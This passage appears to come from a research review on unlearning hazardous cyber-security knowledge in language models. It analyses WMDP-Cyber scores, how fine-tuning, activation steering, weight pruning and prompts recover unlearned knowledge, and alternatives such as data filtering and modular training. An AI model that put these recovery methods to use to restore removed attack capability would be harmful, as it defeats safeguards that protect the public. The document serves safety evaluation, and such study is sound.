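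They call this "ununlearning" and write it as

$$M(\hat{X}) \approx \hat{M}(\text{prompt} + \hat{X})$$

where $M$ is the original model, $\hat{M}$ is the unlearned one and $\hat{X}$ is the forbidden material. With a suitable prompt, the unlearned model responds to that material much as the original did. No unlearning method can do better than a model that never saw the material, and such a model has the same weakness. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers will also have to filter what goes into a model and what comes out.

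The reasoning is sound within its limits, but it is a thought experiment with six features. It requires a model that learns well from its input and retains enough related knowledge. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that models can't perfectly solve every task from a description alone. Someone also has to provide the description, and in their examples this is an adversary who already understands the forbidden concept. An unskilled user could not provide it. The objection to unlearning is therefore strongest if an agent can find the missing description by itself.

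*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) also describes an overlap that makes the objection plausible, in which hazardous and harmless tasks share vocabulary, syntax and reasoning pathways, so standard methods damage legitimate skills. The paper treats this as a technical problem and tries to find a boundary between the two kinds of task. A critic can argue from the same overlap that the more carefully a developer protects legitimate skills, the more of the attacker's skills survive.

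Frontier model developers have made related claims about where hacking ability comes from. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for its security capabilities, which emerged from "general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". In their tests, the model reads a program's source code for possible flaws, then runs the program to confirm or reject them. Amazon drew a compatible conclusion about Nova Premier. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) reports that the model improved clearly on security questions without a corresponding gain on capture-the-flag tasks, which measured its ability to carry out attacks.

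Both statements are weaker support than they first appear. Mythos Preview received no special training in hacking, but it may well have learned a lot about security from its general training text. Its success shows that better general skills make a knowledgeable model a better attacker, but not how the same model would perform without the knowledge. Amazon's result shows that extra knowledge isn't enough when a model lacks the skill to use it. Li and colleagues made the same point when they warned that a high score doesn't necessarily mean danger. An attack may require both knowledge and skill, and if so, removing either would prevent it.

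### How the views combine

The two criticisms are compatible, and Barez and colleagues make both. Each is also consistent with part of the case for unlearning. *Forgetting That Sticks* accepts that earlier methods remove too little but still holds that removal is worth pursuing. Shankar and colleagues share that assumption, since demanding true forgetting of attack techniques would make no sense unless attackers needed them.

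Some attacks may require specific knowledge, while others depend on general skill. In the Cybench task MOTP, the agent had the website's source code and could find the mistake by reading it. An attack on an industrial device with an undocumented protocol gives an agent much less to read, so knowledge stored in the model may matter more. Missing knowledge might also slow an agent down without stopping it, so that it needs twenty attempts instead of two. The solve rate would reflect that loss if the limit on attempts were small, but might not if the limit were generous.

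Some developers already act on more than one of these views. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that Beam's developer left exploit collections and malware source code out of the training data but still tested the finished model's offensive ability with 50 capture-the-flag challenges.

None of the three arguments covers the possibility that unlearning damages a model's overall handling of code. The knowledge score and the solve rate would then fall together, and inferring one from the other would look correct, but both would have fallen because the model was worse with code in general. Defenders who used the model would suffer the same loss.

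### The cruxes in order

The three views disagree about four weak points in the inference from a lower score to weaker attack ability. The order of these points matters because, if the inference fails at one, the later ones may be irrelevant.

1. **Does a fall in the score reflect a loss of hazardous knowledge?** If it doesn't, the score is no guide to what the model knows. *SHRED* (2026), a paper on another unlearning method, describes a question that requires working out what a given C program does, which a model could get wrong without having forgotten anything.
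2. **Has the knowledge left the weights?** If it hasn't, the value of unlearning depends on who has access to the model and how hard they try.
3. **Can an agent regain the knowledge while it works?** This becomes decisive where the knowledge really has gone. If the agent can regain it, deletion costs the attacker some time. If it can't, unskilled users are stuck, as Li and colleagues hope.
4. **How much does the attack depend on that knowledge?** If the answer is very little, unlearning could succeed on the first three points and still leave attack capability almost unchanged.

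Running the same agent on the same hands-on tasks before and after unlearning would measure the combined effect of all four, but would not by itself reveal the cause. If the solve rate stayed the same, the knowledge might have survived, the agent might have regained it, or the tasks might never have required it. Each explanation calls for a different remedy.

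## What a fall in the knowledge score measures

Even a model that knows nothing about security will answer about a quarter of WMDP-Cyber's four-option questions correctly, so the raw score overstates what a model knows. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and picks at random on the rest. Its accuracy $a$ is then

$$a = k + 0.25\,(1-k), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad k = \frac{a-0.25}{0.75}$$

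With Turani and colleagues' GUARD-IT, for example, Zephyr-7B's score fell from 43.10% to 26.47%. After correcting for guessing, the fall is from about 24% to 2%. The table applies the same correction to other published results, with all figures in percent.

| Model and method | Score | Answers known |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, GUARD-IT | 43.1 → 26.5 | 24 → 2 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 44.0 → 28.2 | 25 → 4 |
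| Yi-34B, RMU | 49.7 → 29.0 | 33 → 5 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, RMU | 52.0 → 30.8 | 36 → 8 |
| Gemma 2 9B, LIRA | 58 → 37 | 44 → 16 |

Before unlearning, Zephyr-7B was guessing on three quarters of the questions. Unlearning with GUARD-IT removed its knowledge of the answers to about 440 of the 1,987 questions. An attack usually requires more than one piece of knowledge. If it required three, and the gaps in the model's knowledge were random, Zephyr-7B before unlearning would have had all three in about one case in 70.

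The correction is crude because a model can know enough to rule out some options without knowing the answer. A model that always ruled out two of the four options and guessed between the other two would score about 50%, which the formula would convert to knowing a third of the answers. On a test of this length, a model that guesses on every question will usually score within two points of 25%, so the 2% in the first row could be due to chance.

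### How much of the test the forget set teaches

A fall in the score would be easier to interpret if the forget set contained the facts the questions test. An appendix to *SHRED* reports an automated check of this. The researchers searched the forget set for the longer words in each correct answer (seven or more characters, excluding very common words). At least one of these words appeared for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cyber questions.

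Some of the gap comes from how the collections were made. Li and colleagues built the biology forget set from papers used to write the biology questions, but they gathered the cyber texts by searching GitHub. The biology set also has 24,453 documents against about 1,000 for cyber, and more text produces more accidental matches. The cyber texts are also poor material. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* found that many were copies of GitHub project pages, with at most three meaningful sentences among the menus and buttons.

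A matching word doesn't mean that the text teaches the answer, so the *SHRED* researchers read the first five cyber matches:

- A question about how Windows stores passwords matched on "special", because a text on attacking Android graphics memory contained "specially".
- A question about what a malicious Office macro does matched on "downloads", which appeared in the web address of a router manufacturer.
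- A question about protecting a program's return address matched on "address", in a passage about the hardware addresses of network cards.
- A question asking for the result of a C program's arithmetic matched on "checksum", which appeared in a debugger's warning message.
- A question about setting up a listener in Empire, a tool for controlling compromised machines, matched a text that shows the same command with a different setting.

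Only the last of the five matches was genuine. The researchers estimate from this that the forget set teaches roughly 10% to 15% of the cyber questions. One fifth of 46.1% is about 9%, slightly below their range, but the larger problem is that the sample was very small and consisted of the first five questions, not a random selection. Even in a random sample, one genuine match in five would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 70%, so the forget set could teach almost none of the test or a third of it.

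*SHRED* also treats 46.1% as an upper limit on the overlap, but the real overlap is unknown and could be higher. An answer that is just a short command name has no seven-letter word to match, and a text can explain the same idea in different words. The comparison does show that the cyber forget set and the cyber test overlap much less than their biology counterparts.

The researchers use their estimate to explain why some methods lower the WMDP-Cyber score much more than others. Their own method, which lowers the probability of the most informative words in each forget-set text, reduced the score by only about 3 to 5 points. RMU, which scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text, reduced it by 15.8. They infer that RMU disrupts the model's reasoning about the whole subject, including questions that the forget set does not cover.

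Simple arithmetic supports them if their estimate is right. Suppose the forget set teaches the answers to 15% of the questions and Zephyr-7B knew all of them. If it then had to guess on those questions, its score would fall by about 11 points, still well below the 15.8-point fall under RMU. If it had answered those questions correctly only as often as the others, its score would fall by less than 3 points.

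Two objections weaken the inference. If a model could learn the answers to a third of the test from the forget set, the conflict disappears. Li and colleagues also wanted their method to generalize from a sample of hacking texts to the rest of the subject, so a fall on questions outside the forget set could be a success. The size of the fall doesn't show whether a method removes related facts or leaves the model unable to handle the topic. RMU's gibberish replies suggest the second.

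A fall in the score is also harder to interpret because almost half of the questions in the test's first version required reading code or data. Li and colleagues counted 410 questions on assembly code, 380 on source functions and 300 on network packets, out of 2,225. A model that does worse on these may have become worse at reading code, which would hinder an agent more than forgetting a fact about a tool.

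### Why the ideal score is above 25%

Papers on unlearning usually treat a score of 25% as the target, which is right only if every question tests something a model should forget. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, which introduces the LIRA method, human raters judged that 20 of a sample of 128 WMDP-Cyber questions did not test dangerous knowledge. One was about the command that changes a file's permissions, and another was about the command that compresses files.

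A perfectly unlearned model should guess on the other 108 questions and do as well as before on these 20. The model in the experiment, Gemma 2 9B, originally scored 58% on the whole test. If it also scored 58% on the harmless questions, its ideal score would be

$$\frac{0.25 \times 108 + 0.58 \times 20}{128} = \frac{27 + 11.6}{128} \approx 30\%$$

The harmless questions are more basic than most, so 58% is probably too low for them, and Gemma 2 9B answered all three of the paper's examples correctly. If it could answer all 20, the ideal score would rise to $(27+20)/128$, or about 37%.

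LIRA's result is 37%, at the top of this range. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers had set training to stop once accuracy fell below 38%. We also can't tell from the total which questions the model still answers correctly. It could have kept the harmless knowledge and lost the rest, as intended, or kept some of each. The audit is reasonably solid for its size. Since 20 of the 128 audited questions were harmless, the share in the full test is probably between 10% and 23%, although other raters might classify some questions differently.

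The same calculation for Zephyr-7B, which originally scored 44%, gives an ideal score of at least 28%. RMU's 28.2% is almost exactly that. The later methods that report 26.47% and 25.3% fall below the ideal, but they rank higher in a table that orders methods by how close they come to 25%. A model that scores 25.3% has very likely lost harmless knowledge, such as how to compress a file, as well as knowledge of how to attack a server.

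### Answering without knowing

Badly written options often give the answer away, but the correction for guessing assumes that a model without the knowledge picks at random. *Deep Ignorance* reports that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP. It also reports that three language models shown only the options scored between 50% and 55%, and that all three were right on the same 405 of the 1,273 questions.

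Because of these shortcuts, a model can score above chance without knowing the answers. The same study trained a model from scratch on data with the hazardous biology filtered out. That model still got 40% of the questions right overall, with 49% on the 405 easily guessed questions and 35% on the rest. Corrected for guessing, the overall score implies that it knew a fifth of the answers. When the researchers made it judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, its score fell to about chance.

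Circuit breaking disrupts a model's activations on hazardous text, much as RMU does. Models that had read the hazardous material and then undergone circuit breaking scored lower on the multiple-choice questions than filtered models, which had read almost none of it. When the answer options were hidden, the filtered models scored slightly lower. Disruption can therefore push a multiple-choice score below the level that ignorance alone would produce, apparently because it also stops the model from using clues in the options.

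All of this evidence concerns biology, and the figures don't carry over to WMDP-Cyber because its questions are different. In the checksum question, for example, all four options are strings of the same length, so picking the longest doesn't help. Some other unlearning tests do have shortcuts. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* reports that Gemma 2 9B scored above 63% on a test about invented authors before it had read anything about them, and that many of the questions had to be discarded. Showing a model WMDP-Cyber's answer options without the questions would measure how much the same problem affects that test.

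The scoring procedure can also mislead, because a model may split the probability it gives an answer between "A" and "a". The same researchers found many cases where adding the probabilities of equivalent forms changed the winning answer. They also note that a model trained to answer A to everything would appear to have forgotten the subject. They conclude that a low score is necessary but not sufficient for successful unlearning.

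### Which concepts the model loses

A single score also doesn't show which parts of the subject a model has lost. *Beyond Single-Value Metrics* (Lang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces UNCD-Cyber, a test designed to measure this. Its questions cover techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' methods, grouped into 13 areas such as reconnaissance and privilege escalation (gaining more control over a machine than one's account allows). GPT-4o wrote the questions and seven doctoral students checked them. About 26,000 easy questions each test one technique, and about 8,000 harder ones describe a scenario and test two techniques on average.

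Lang and colleagues analyzed the answers with a method that education researchers use to work out what a student has mastered. Each version of a model, at each stage of unlearning, counts as one student. The analysis predicts the probability $\hat{y}$ that a student answers a question correctly as

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\big(f\big((\theta - \beta)\odot Q\big)\big)$$

where $\theta$ lists the student's mastery of each concept, $\beta$ lists how hard the question is on each concept, and $Q$ marks with ones and zeros the concepts that the question involves. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry, so that only the relevant concepts count. The function $f$ rises with mastery, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. Fitting the formula to thousands of answers yields an estimate of $\theta$ for every version of the model.

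The researchers applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, using reports on real cyberattacks as the forget set. Average mastery had a correlation of at least 0.93 with plain accuracy in both versions of the analysis that they trained on the answers. The single score is therefore a fair summary of average mastery, but it doesn't show differences between concepts. Two methods left Llama-3-8B with nearly the same accuracy, 56.3% and 57.4%, but one had mainly removed knowledge of how attackers acquire servers and accounts before an attack, while the other had weakened several areas a little. A third method lowered accuracy from 62.0% to 50.1% but left knowledge of reconnaissance largely unaffected.

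In a real attack, how the knowledge loss is distributed across stages could matter more than the average loss. An intruder has to get through every stage, so losing all the knowledge needed for one essential stage might stop an attack that a mild loss everywhere would only slow down. Lang and colleagues argue that a model that retains some concepts after unlearning can still produce malicious output. They tested this only with more multiple-choice questions, so it remains a hypothesis about attacks.

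### Damage to neighboring subjects

UNCD-Cyber includes about 2,000 questions on ordinary computer science, such as data structures and computer organization. A well-targeted unlearning method would not change a model's score on these questions. The table gives some of the results in percent, except for the last column, which rates how well the model holds a conversation from 1 to 10.

| Model and method | Cyberattack questions | Computer science | MMLU | Conversation |
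|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, no unlearning | 62.0 | 57.2 | 62.2 | 5.6 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 13.9 | 16.0 | 28.6 | 1.0 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 16.8 | 30.2 | 59.8 | 4.0 |
| NPO with a retain term | 50.1 | 55.3 | 60.0 | 5.2 |
| RMU | 58.7 | 56.6 | 61.1 | 5.4 |
| Mistral-7B, no unlearning | 58.9 | 54.2 | 59.1 | 1.7 |
| NPO with a retain term | 27.2 | 39.7 | 42.8 | 1.0 |
| RMU | 48.9 | 49.6 | 49.9 | 1.6 |

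Unlearning that lowered accuracy on the cyberattack questions nearly always lowered accuracy on ordinary computer science too, with a correlation of 0.97 across all the models and methods. The most selective result in the table is NPO with a retain term on Llama-3-8B, which lowered accuracy by 12 points on the attack questions and only 2 on computer science, but left most of the attack knowledge in place. RMU barely changed Llama-3-8B. On Mistral-7B, it lowered accuracy by 10 points on the attack questions and 9 on MMLU, a much worse tradeoff than Li and colleagues reported for Zephyr-7B.

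A general exam can miss damage to a specific subject. After unlearning by gradient ascent with a retain term, Llama-3-8B lost 27 points on computer science but only 2 on MMLU, the usual test of whether a model's other abilities survived.

The same rows contain scores far below the 25% a model would get by guessing, which lack of knowledge can't explain. The model trained with gradient ascent alone scored 13.9% on thousands of questions, so it must have been choosing wrong answers more often than chance or failing to give usable ones. It also had the lowest possible conversation rating and was probably producing broken text. Correcting its score for guessing gives a knowledge share of minus 15%, a sign that the score no longer measures knowledge.

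Li, Zhang and colleagues measured Zephyr-7B's losses in two subjects close to the WMDP material. Their table includes projected-gradient unlearning, which restricts training to changes that matter little for the retained text, and latent adversarial training, which trains the model to resist internal disturbances that would restore the knowledge. The last two columns come from MMLU, and all figures are percentages.

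| Method | WMDP-Cyber | College computer science | Computer security |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 44.0 | 50 | 65 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 29.9 | 49 | 37 |
| Projected-gradient unlearning | 32.5 | 50 | 62 |
| RMU | 28.2 | 49 | 45 |
| Latent adversarial training | 26.4 | 50 | 46 |
| AGTAO | 25.3 | 51 | 68 |

Scores on computer science held up, but scores on introductory security mostly did not. Gradient ascent with a retain term lowered the computer security score by 28 points, but because MMLU has 57 subjects, that loss can move the overall average by only about half a point. Each of the two subjects has only 100 questions, so differences of a few points are not meaningful, but the drops to 37%, 45% and 46% are too large to be chance.

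AGTAO, the method proposed by Li, Zhang and colleagues, has the lowest WMDP-Cyber score and no loss on MMLU's computer security questions, but the audit of harmless questions casts doubt on whether it removes only hazardous knowledge. If the model still answered the harmless WMDP questions as accurately as Zephyr-7B originally answered the whole test, it would have to score about 22% on the hazardous ones, which is worse than guessing. More likely, it now fails the harmless WMDP questions while passing similar ones in MMLU. That would mean its apparent ignorance depends on where a question comes from or how it is worded.

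### Telling removal from damage

If a method removes only hazardous facts, the model should fail the questions that require them but still answer basic questions on Linux and security correctly. Zephyr-7B's WMDP-Cyber score would then be between 28% and 37%.

Evaluators could check for this by scoring different kinds of WMDP-Cyber questions separately. The checksum question supplies the whole program, so a model that could work out the result before unlearning should still be able to afterward. If accuracy falls on such questions, the model has become worse at reading code. The check requires a stronger model than Zephyr-7B, which was probably guessing on most of these questions even before unlearning. Counting how often the model picks each answer letter would show whether it always gives the same one.

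The model may merely have become worse at taking tests, which is harder to rule out. *Deep Ignorance* ruled this out for its filtered model by training it on nearly 100,000 unrelated multiple-choice documents. The model's score on the harder biology questions rose by only about 2 points, so unfamiliarity with the format wasn't the main cause of its low score. The same check is less informative for an unlearned model. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to undo circuit breaking in *Deep Ignorance*, so a rise in the score could come from recovered knowledge as well as from practice with the format.

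Two agents could show the same fall in the knowledge score and still have very different abilities. If unlearning removed only the targeted facts, an agent could still list files, read source code and correct a command that failed. It would probably do about as well as before on the Cybench task MOTP. It would fail mainly on tasks that required a missing fact, so its solve rate would fall unevenly and perhaps only slightly.

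General damage to the model would lower the solve rate on every task, because an agent that can no longer follow a program or interpret an error message will fail even at steps unrelated to hacking.

If only hazardous text disrupts the model's output, the results would be erratic. An agent builds on its earlier output, so one burst of gibberish could ruin the rest of an attempt, while another equally difficult task might never trigger the problem.

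## Whether the knowledge leaves the weights

A little further training may bring back an answer that unlearning has only hidden. If the answer is no longer in the weights, an attacker has to find it elsewhere and teach it to the model.

### How a relearning test works

The obvious test is to retrain the unlearned model on the forget set. When Li and colleagues did this with RMU, the model's score recovered. This result is ambiguous because the model may have learned the removed material again.

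In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) test whether unlearned facts are still in the weights. They take facts that can't be guessed from one another, unlearn all of them, and then retrain the model on only some. If the others come back too, they must have been in the weights all along. For example, one of their questions is about the main drawback of a well-known attack toolkit and another is about what a Linux security mode restricts, so learning the first answer doesn't help anyone guess the second.

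Their definition of real removal is strict. If $\theta$ stands for the weights after the original training, $U(\theta)$ for the weights after unlearning, and $Y$ for the correct answer to a question, then removal is complete when

$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Had it dated from 1949, a model that had truly unlearned the date would have ended up with the same weights, apart from chance differences in training. Nobody can compute this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger use accuracy on the held-back facts as an estimate.

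They ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, with dates of historical events, exam questions from MMLU, and 785 questions from the biology and cyber parts of WMDP. To get these 785, they discarded near-duplicates and questions that test a skill, such as working out a program's output. They retrained each model on 628 questions, tested it on another 157, and reported

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

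with both accuracies measured on the held-back questions. The rate was at least 88% for RMU, for gradient ascent with a retain term, and for training on wrong answers, as long as unlearning had cost the model no more than 5% of its accuracy on other subjects. Most of the lost accuracy also came back in the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released.

The 88% recovery rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge was recovered because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60%, a model that knew nothing would still have a recovery rate of 42%. A model with a recovery rate of 88% would score about 53%, which after correcting for guessing is still roughly four fifths of the original knowledge.

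The researchers also fine-tuned the model on a fourth set of facts, the birth years of invented people, and then unlearned them. After unlearning by gradient ascent or by training on wrong answers, the recovery rate stayed below 35%, close to guessing. Retraining on some facts therefore doesn't automatically raise the score on others. Knowledge from a brief round of fine-tuning also appears easier to remove than knowledge from the original training, so experiments with invented facts can make an unlearning method look more durable than it is.

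The test can prove that knowledge is still present, but it can't prove that the knowledge is gone, because a method might hide each fact separately, so that recovering one doesn't help recover the others. The test also covers only facts, while attacking a computer requires a good deal of skill. Deeb and Roger point out that a skill such as coding is hard to divide into independent pieces.

### Cyber results on Zephyr-7B

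In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) report separate figures for cyber security. They took the released RMU version of Zephyr-7B and trained two more versions, one with NPO and one with DPO, a standard method for teaching a model to refuse. Then they tried several ways of recovering the knowledge. The table gives percent accuracy on WMDP-Cyber, where the original model scored 42.6%.

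| Recovery method | RMU | NPO | Refusal training (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 32.7 | 33.5 |
| Fine-tuning on five forget-set texts | 41.7 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Canceling the change in the activations | 41.6 | 23.4 | 36.9 |
| Deleting a small share of the weights | 41.8 | 33.1 | 33.6 |

RMU lowered the model's score by 14.9 points, and training on five texts restored 14.0 of them, or about 280 correct answers. Five texts can't have taught the model that many answers, because *SHRED* roughly estimates that the whole forget set teaches only 200 to 300.

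The last two rows are even better evidence that RMU leaves the knowledge in the weights, because they involve no new training text. In one, the researchers compared the model's activations before and after unlearning and subtracted the difference while the model ran. In the other, they deleted the weights that seemed most responsible for the lower score. Deleting weights can't add knowledge to a model, so the answers must still have been there after unlearning.

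RMU produced the lowest score of the three methods, but its effect was the easiest to undo. NPO was harder to reverse. Deleting weights restored little of the lost performance, and canceling the change in the activations reduced the model to chance on general subjects as well. Fine-tuning still restored about three quarters of the performance lost to NPO.

These results also explain why Li and colleagues found no trace of the knowledge when they applied classifiers to the model's activations. RMU scrambles the activations but leaves most of the weights unchanged. Łucki and colleagues likewise got only 30.0% right when they tried to read cyber answers directly from the RMU model's activations.

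The researchers trust their biology figures more because unlearning lowers the biology score much further, so small fluctuations matter less. Five forget-set texts raised the RMU model's biology score from 29.9% to 62.4%, compared with 64.4% for the original model.

### Recovery through harmless training

Fine-tuning on non-hazardous text can also restore an unlearned model's score. In the biology experiments, Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned the RMU model on ten texts from the retain set, which by design excludes the hazardous material, and its score rose to 61.6%. Fine-tuning on a thousand such texts fully restored the scores of all three models.

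Fine-tuning a model on harmless text can restore knowledge it was trained to forget, which researchers call benign relearning. The usual explanation was that the text covers a related topic, but Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that the form of the sentences matters more. They made a model forget the names of ten invented authors, then fine-tuned it on one of two harmless sets. The first contained other facts about the same authors, such as their birthplaces. The second asked for the names of different authors in the same kind of sentence, and it restored the forgotten names far more readily. When the names had been unlearned with one round of gradient ascent, the second set restored them in a few steps, while the first recovered nothing even with long training.

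Yoon and colleagues also reexamined an earlier WMDP comparison in which related topics had an advantage. Most of that advantage disappeared once every set received the same amount of training. If the pattern holds for cyber security, a company could accidentally restore security knowledge by fine-tuning an unlearned model on its own customer questions.

Their remedy is to reword the forget set in many ways before unlearning, which made the forgotten names much harder to recover. The evidence comes mainly from authors the model had learned about through fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger found that knowledge learned this way is easier to remove, so the remedy may work less well on security facts from the original training.

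The best recent cyber figures come from *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* by Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026). They tested three current open-weight models, at least two of which have 26 billion parameters or more. They made each model unlearn the WMDP cyber texts, then gave it ordinary instruction training on 250 million tokens that were not selected to restore security knowledge. The table shows WMDP-Cyber accuracy in percent before and after that training. PDU is a recent method that treats unlearning as a constrained optimization problem, and REX is the researchers' own method.

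| Method | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 57.6 → 55.3 | 58.9 → 59.1 | 50.8 → 51.1 |
| RMU | 27.5 → 40.6 | 35.7 → 51.2 | 26.8 → 35.7 |
| NPO | 41.9 → 49.4 | 41.4 → 50.6 | 44.1 → 46.5 |
| PDU | 42.4 → 45.5 | 27.8 → 40.1 | 25.1 → 35.5 |
| REX | 28.2 → 27.3 | 26.3 → 29.8 | 29.4 → 34.0 |

Training for another purpose restored between 37% and 67% of the points lost under RMU. That is a large share for such training, but less than the 94% that Łucki and colleagues recovered with five hacking texts, and less than the 64% to 97% that the same training restored in biology. Some of the gain could be new learning, because the researchers removed life-science material from the training data but not security material. Models that had never undergone unlearning gained almost nothing from the data, which suggests it taught little new about security, although it could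 still have retaught the unlearned models things the original models already knew.

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, by Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), sorts such outcomes by whether brief retraining restores the forgotten material and whether unlearning also damaged what the model was supposed to keep. The tests used research abstracts, program code and mathematics, but no security questions. After a single unlearning request, most methods had done limited damage, and retraining easily restored the forgotten material. One form of gradient ascent lowered Yi-6B's accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, and retraining brought it back to about 77%. Many successive requests or larger training steps sometimes caused losses that retraining couldn't repair, but the rest of the model was usually ruined too.

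Part of the retraining in that study used the forget set itself, so a restored score is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than in Deeb and Roger's design. Xu and colleagues support their interpretation by comparing the models' internal activations, which often stayed close to the original model's even when accuracy had collapsed. A small change near the output can spoil a model's answers while leaving the earlier processing almost intact. Xu and colleagues found one case that looked like permanent, targeted forgetting, which they describe as exceptionally hard to achieve.

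An attacker may not need to train the model. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2027) found that carefully chosen prompts recovered part of the lost cyber score for several unlearning methods.

### Moving the knowledge into parts that come out

REX, the method in the last row of the table, is meant to solve this by storing the hazardous knowledge in a separate part of the model. It works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small sub-networks called experts and a router selects a few of them for each token.

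Jin and colleagues first find the experts that hazardous text activates more than ordinary text does, and add copies of eight of them to every layer. They then train the model on both kinds of text. Hazardous text updates only the new experts, while ordinary text updates only the old ones and is processed without the new ones. The router learns to send hazardous text to the new experts. Before release, the developer deletes the new experts and applies a light round of RMU to remove any remaining hazardous knowledge.

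On Qwen3.5, putting the new experts back into the cleaned-up model raised its cyber score from 28.2% to 46.5%, so the experts held much of the knowledge. A developer could therefore keep the model with the experts for approved security professionals and release the version without them. Other abilities declined only slightly in most tests, but Gemma 4's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 71.4% to 53.6% before further training recovered most of the loss.

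The researchers measured REX's stability in the table by running the 250 million tokens of training with the new experts still attached and deleting them afterward, so the experts could absorb any security knowledge that came back. This is a fair test of what a developer does before release, but someone who downloads the public model will train it without those experts, and the table doesn't show how much knowledge would return then. REX also finished less than two points below RMU and PDU on Gemma 4.

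### Keeping the knowledge out of training

A model can't recover knowledge it never learned. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with biological hazards by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. To find text to leave out, the researchers had a language model list technical terms from biology papers, then flagged any document that contained at least two. The strictest version dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the main training text. A looser version used a small classifier in the final phase of training to keep flagged documents it judged harmless. Filtering increased compute by less than 1%, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

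They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on biothreat-related text. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens. Circuit breaking and a strengthened version of it failed after less than a tenth as much training. Because these attacks used relevant text, they measured how much teaching a model needs, which is a harsher test than checking whether hidden knowledge resurfaces.

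Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual words and phrases in the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. A classifier marked the medical tokens, and the training software either ignored them when updating the model or replaced them with a blank marker. With the blank marker, the largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training an unfiltered model with about one thirtieth of the computing power.

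Rathi and Radford also compared filtering with RMU by measuring how much medical text each model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one. The RMU model needed 13 times less text than the model trained with the blank-marker method, but only 1.5 times less than the model trained on filtered documents. *Deep Ignorance*, which also filtered whole documents, found a much larger, tenfold advantage for filtering. The two studies differ in subject, model size, unlearning method and measure of recovery, so the tenfold figure may not hold for filtering in general. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, RMU's disadvantage grew as the models got larger.

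Neither study filtered cyber security text. A keyword list would probably work less well there than in biology, because attack texts share much of their vocabulary with ordinary programming. Filtering by token might work better, since a manual or code repository can contain a few dangerous lines among thousands of useful ones.

### Modules for separate subjects

Filtering produces one model with one set of abilities, so a developer that also wants a full version for defenders needs a second training run. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) introduced GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), a method that produces several versions from one run, and they included cyber security among their subjects.

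Each layer of the model has a large core and four small modules, one each for virology, cyber security, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, a fairly rare programming language. The layer adds up the outputs of whichever parts are on:

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

Here $h_{\text{in}}$ is the layer's input, $E_1$ is the core, and the other $E_i$ are the modules. Each $m_i$ is 1 if part $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on.

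During training, security papers pass through both the core and the cyber module. Every update from these papers changes the module, but only about half also change the core, so most security-specific knowledge collects in the module. General text always changes the core. In a fifth of cases the software also switches on a random module, which teaches the core to work with or without modules. To produce a version without cyber knowledge, the developer turns off or deletes the cyber module.

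Roland and colleagues judge the result by how well a model predicts text on a subject. Prediction error is hard to interpret by itself, so they convert it into a compute ratio:

$$\text{CR} = \frac{s(\ell_{\text{model}})}{s(\ell_{\text{baseline}})}$$

where $\ell$ is a model's prediction error on the subject and $s(\ell)$ is the number of training steps an ordinary model needs to reach that error. A ratio of 1 means the model predicts security papers as well as an ordinary model trained on everything. A ratio of 0.6 means it does only as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through its training.

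The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million on each special subject. Averaged over the subjects, GRAM retained the wanted knowledge and lost the unwanted knowledge about as well as separately filtered models did, and it needed one training run instead of five.

The researchers then tried to restore each removed subject by fine-tuning on 512 passages, about 0.5 million tokens, for up to 200 passes and keeping the best result. GRAM again resisted this about as well as filtering. The same fine-tuning undid most of the effect of MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the forget set.

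GRAM had a clear advantage over filtering when half of the training text carried no subject label. In a test with a 400-million-parameter model, the compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering. Roland and colleagues think that once a module has specialized, it also absorbs similar unlabeled text. This would be useful in cyber security, where labeling every dangerous passage is unrealistic.

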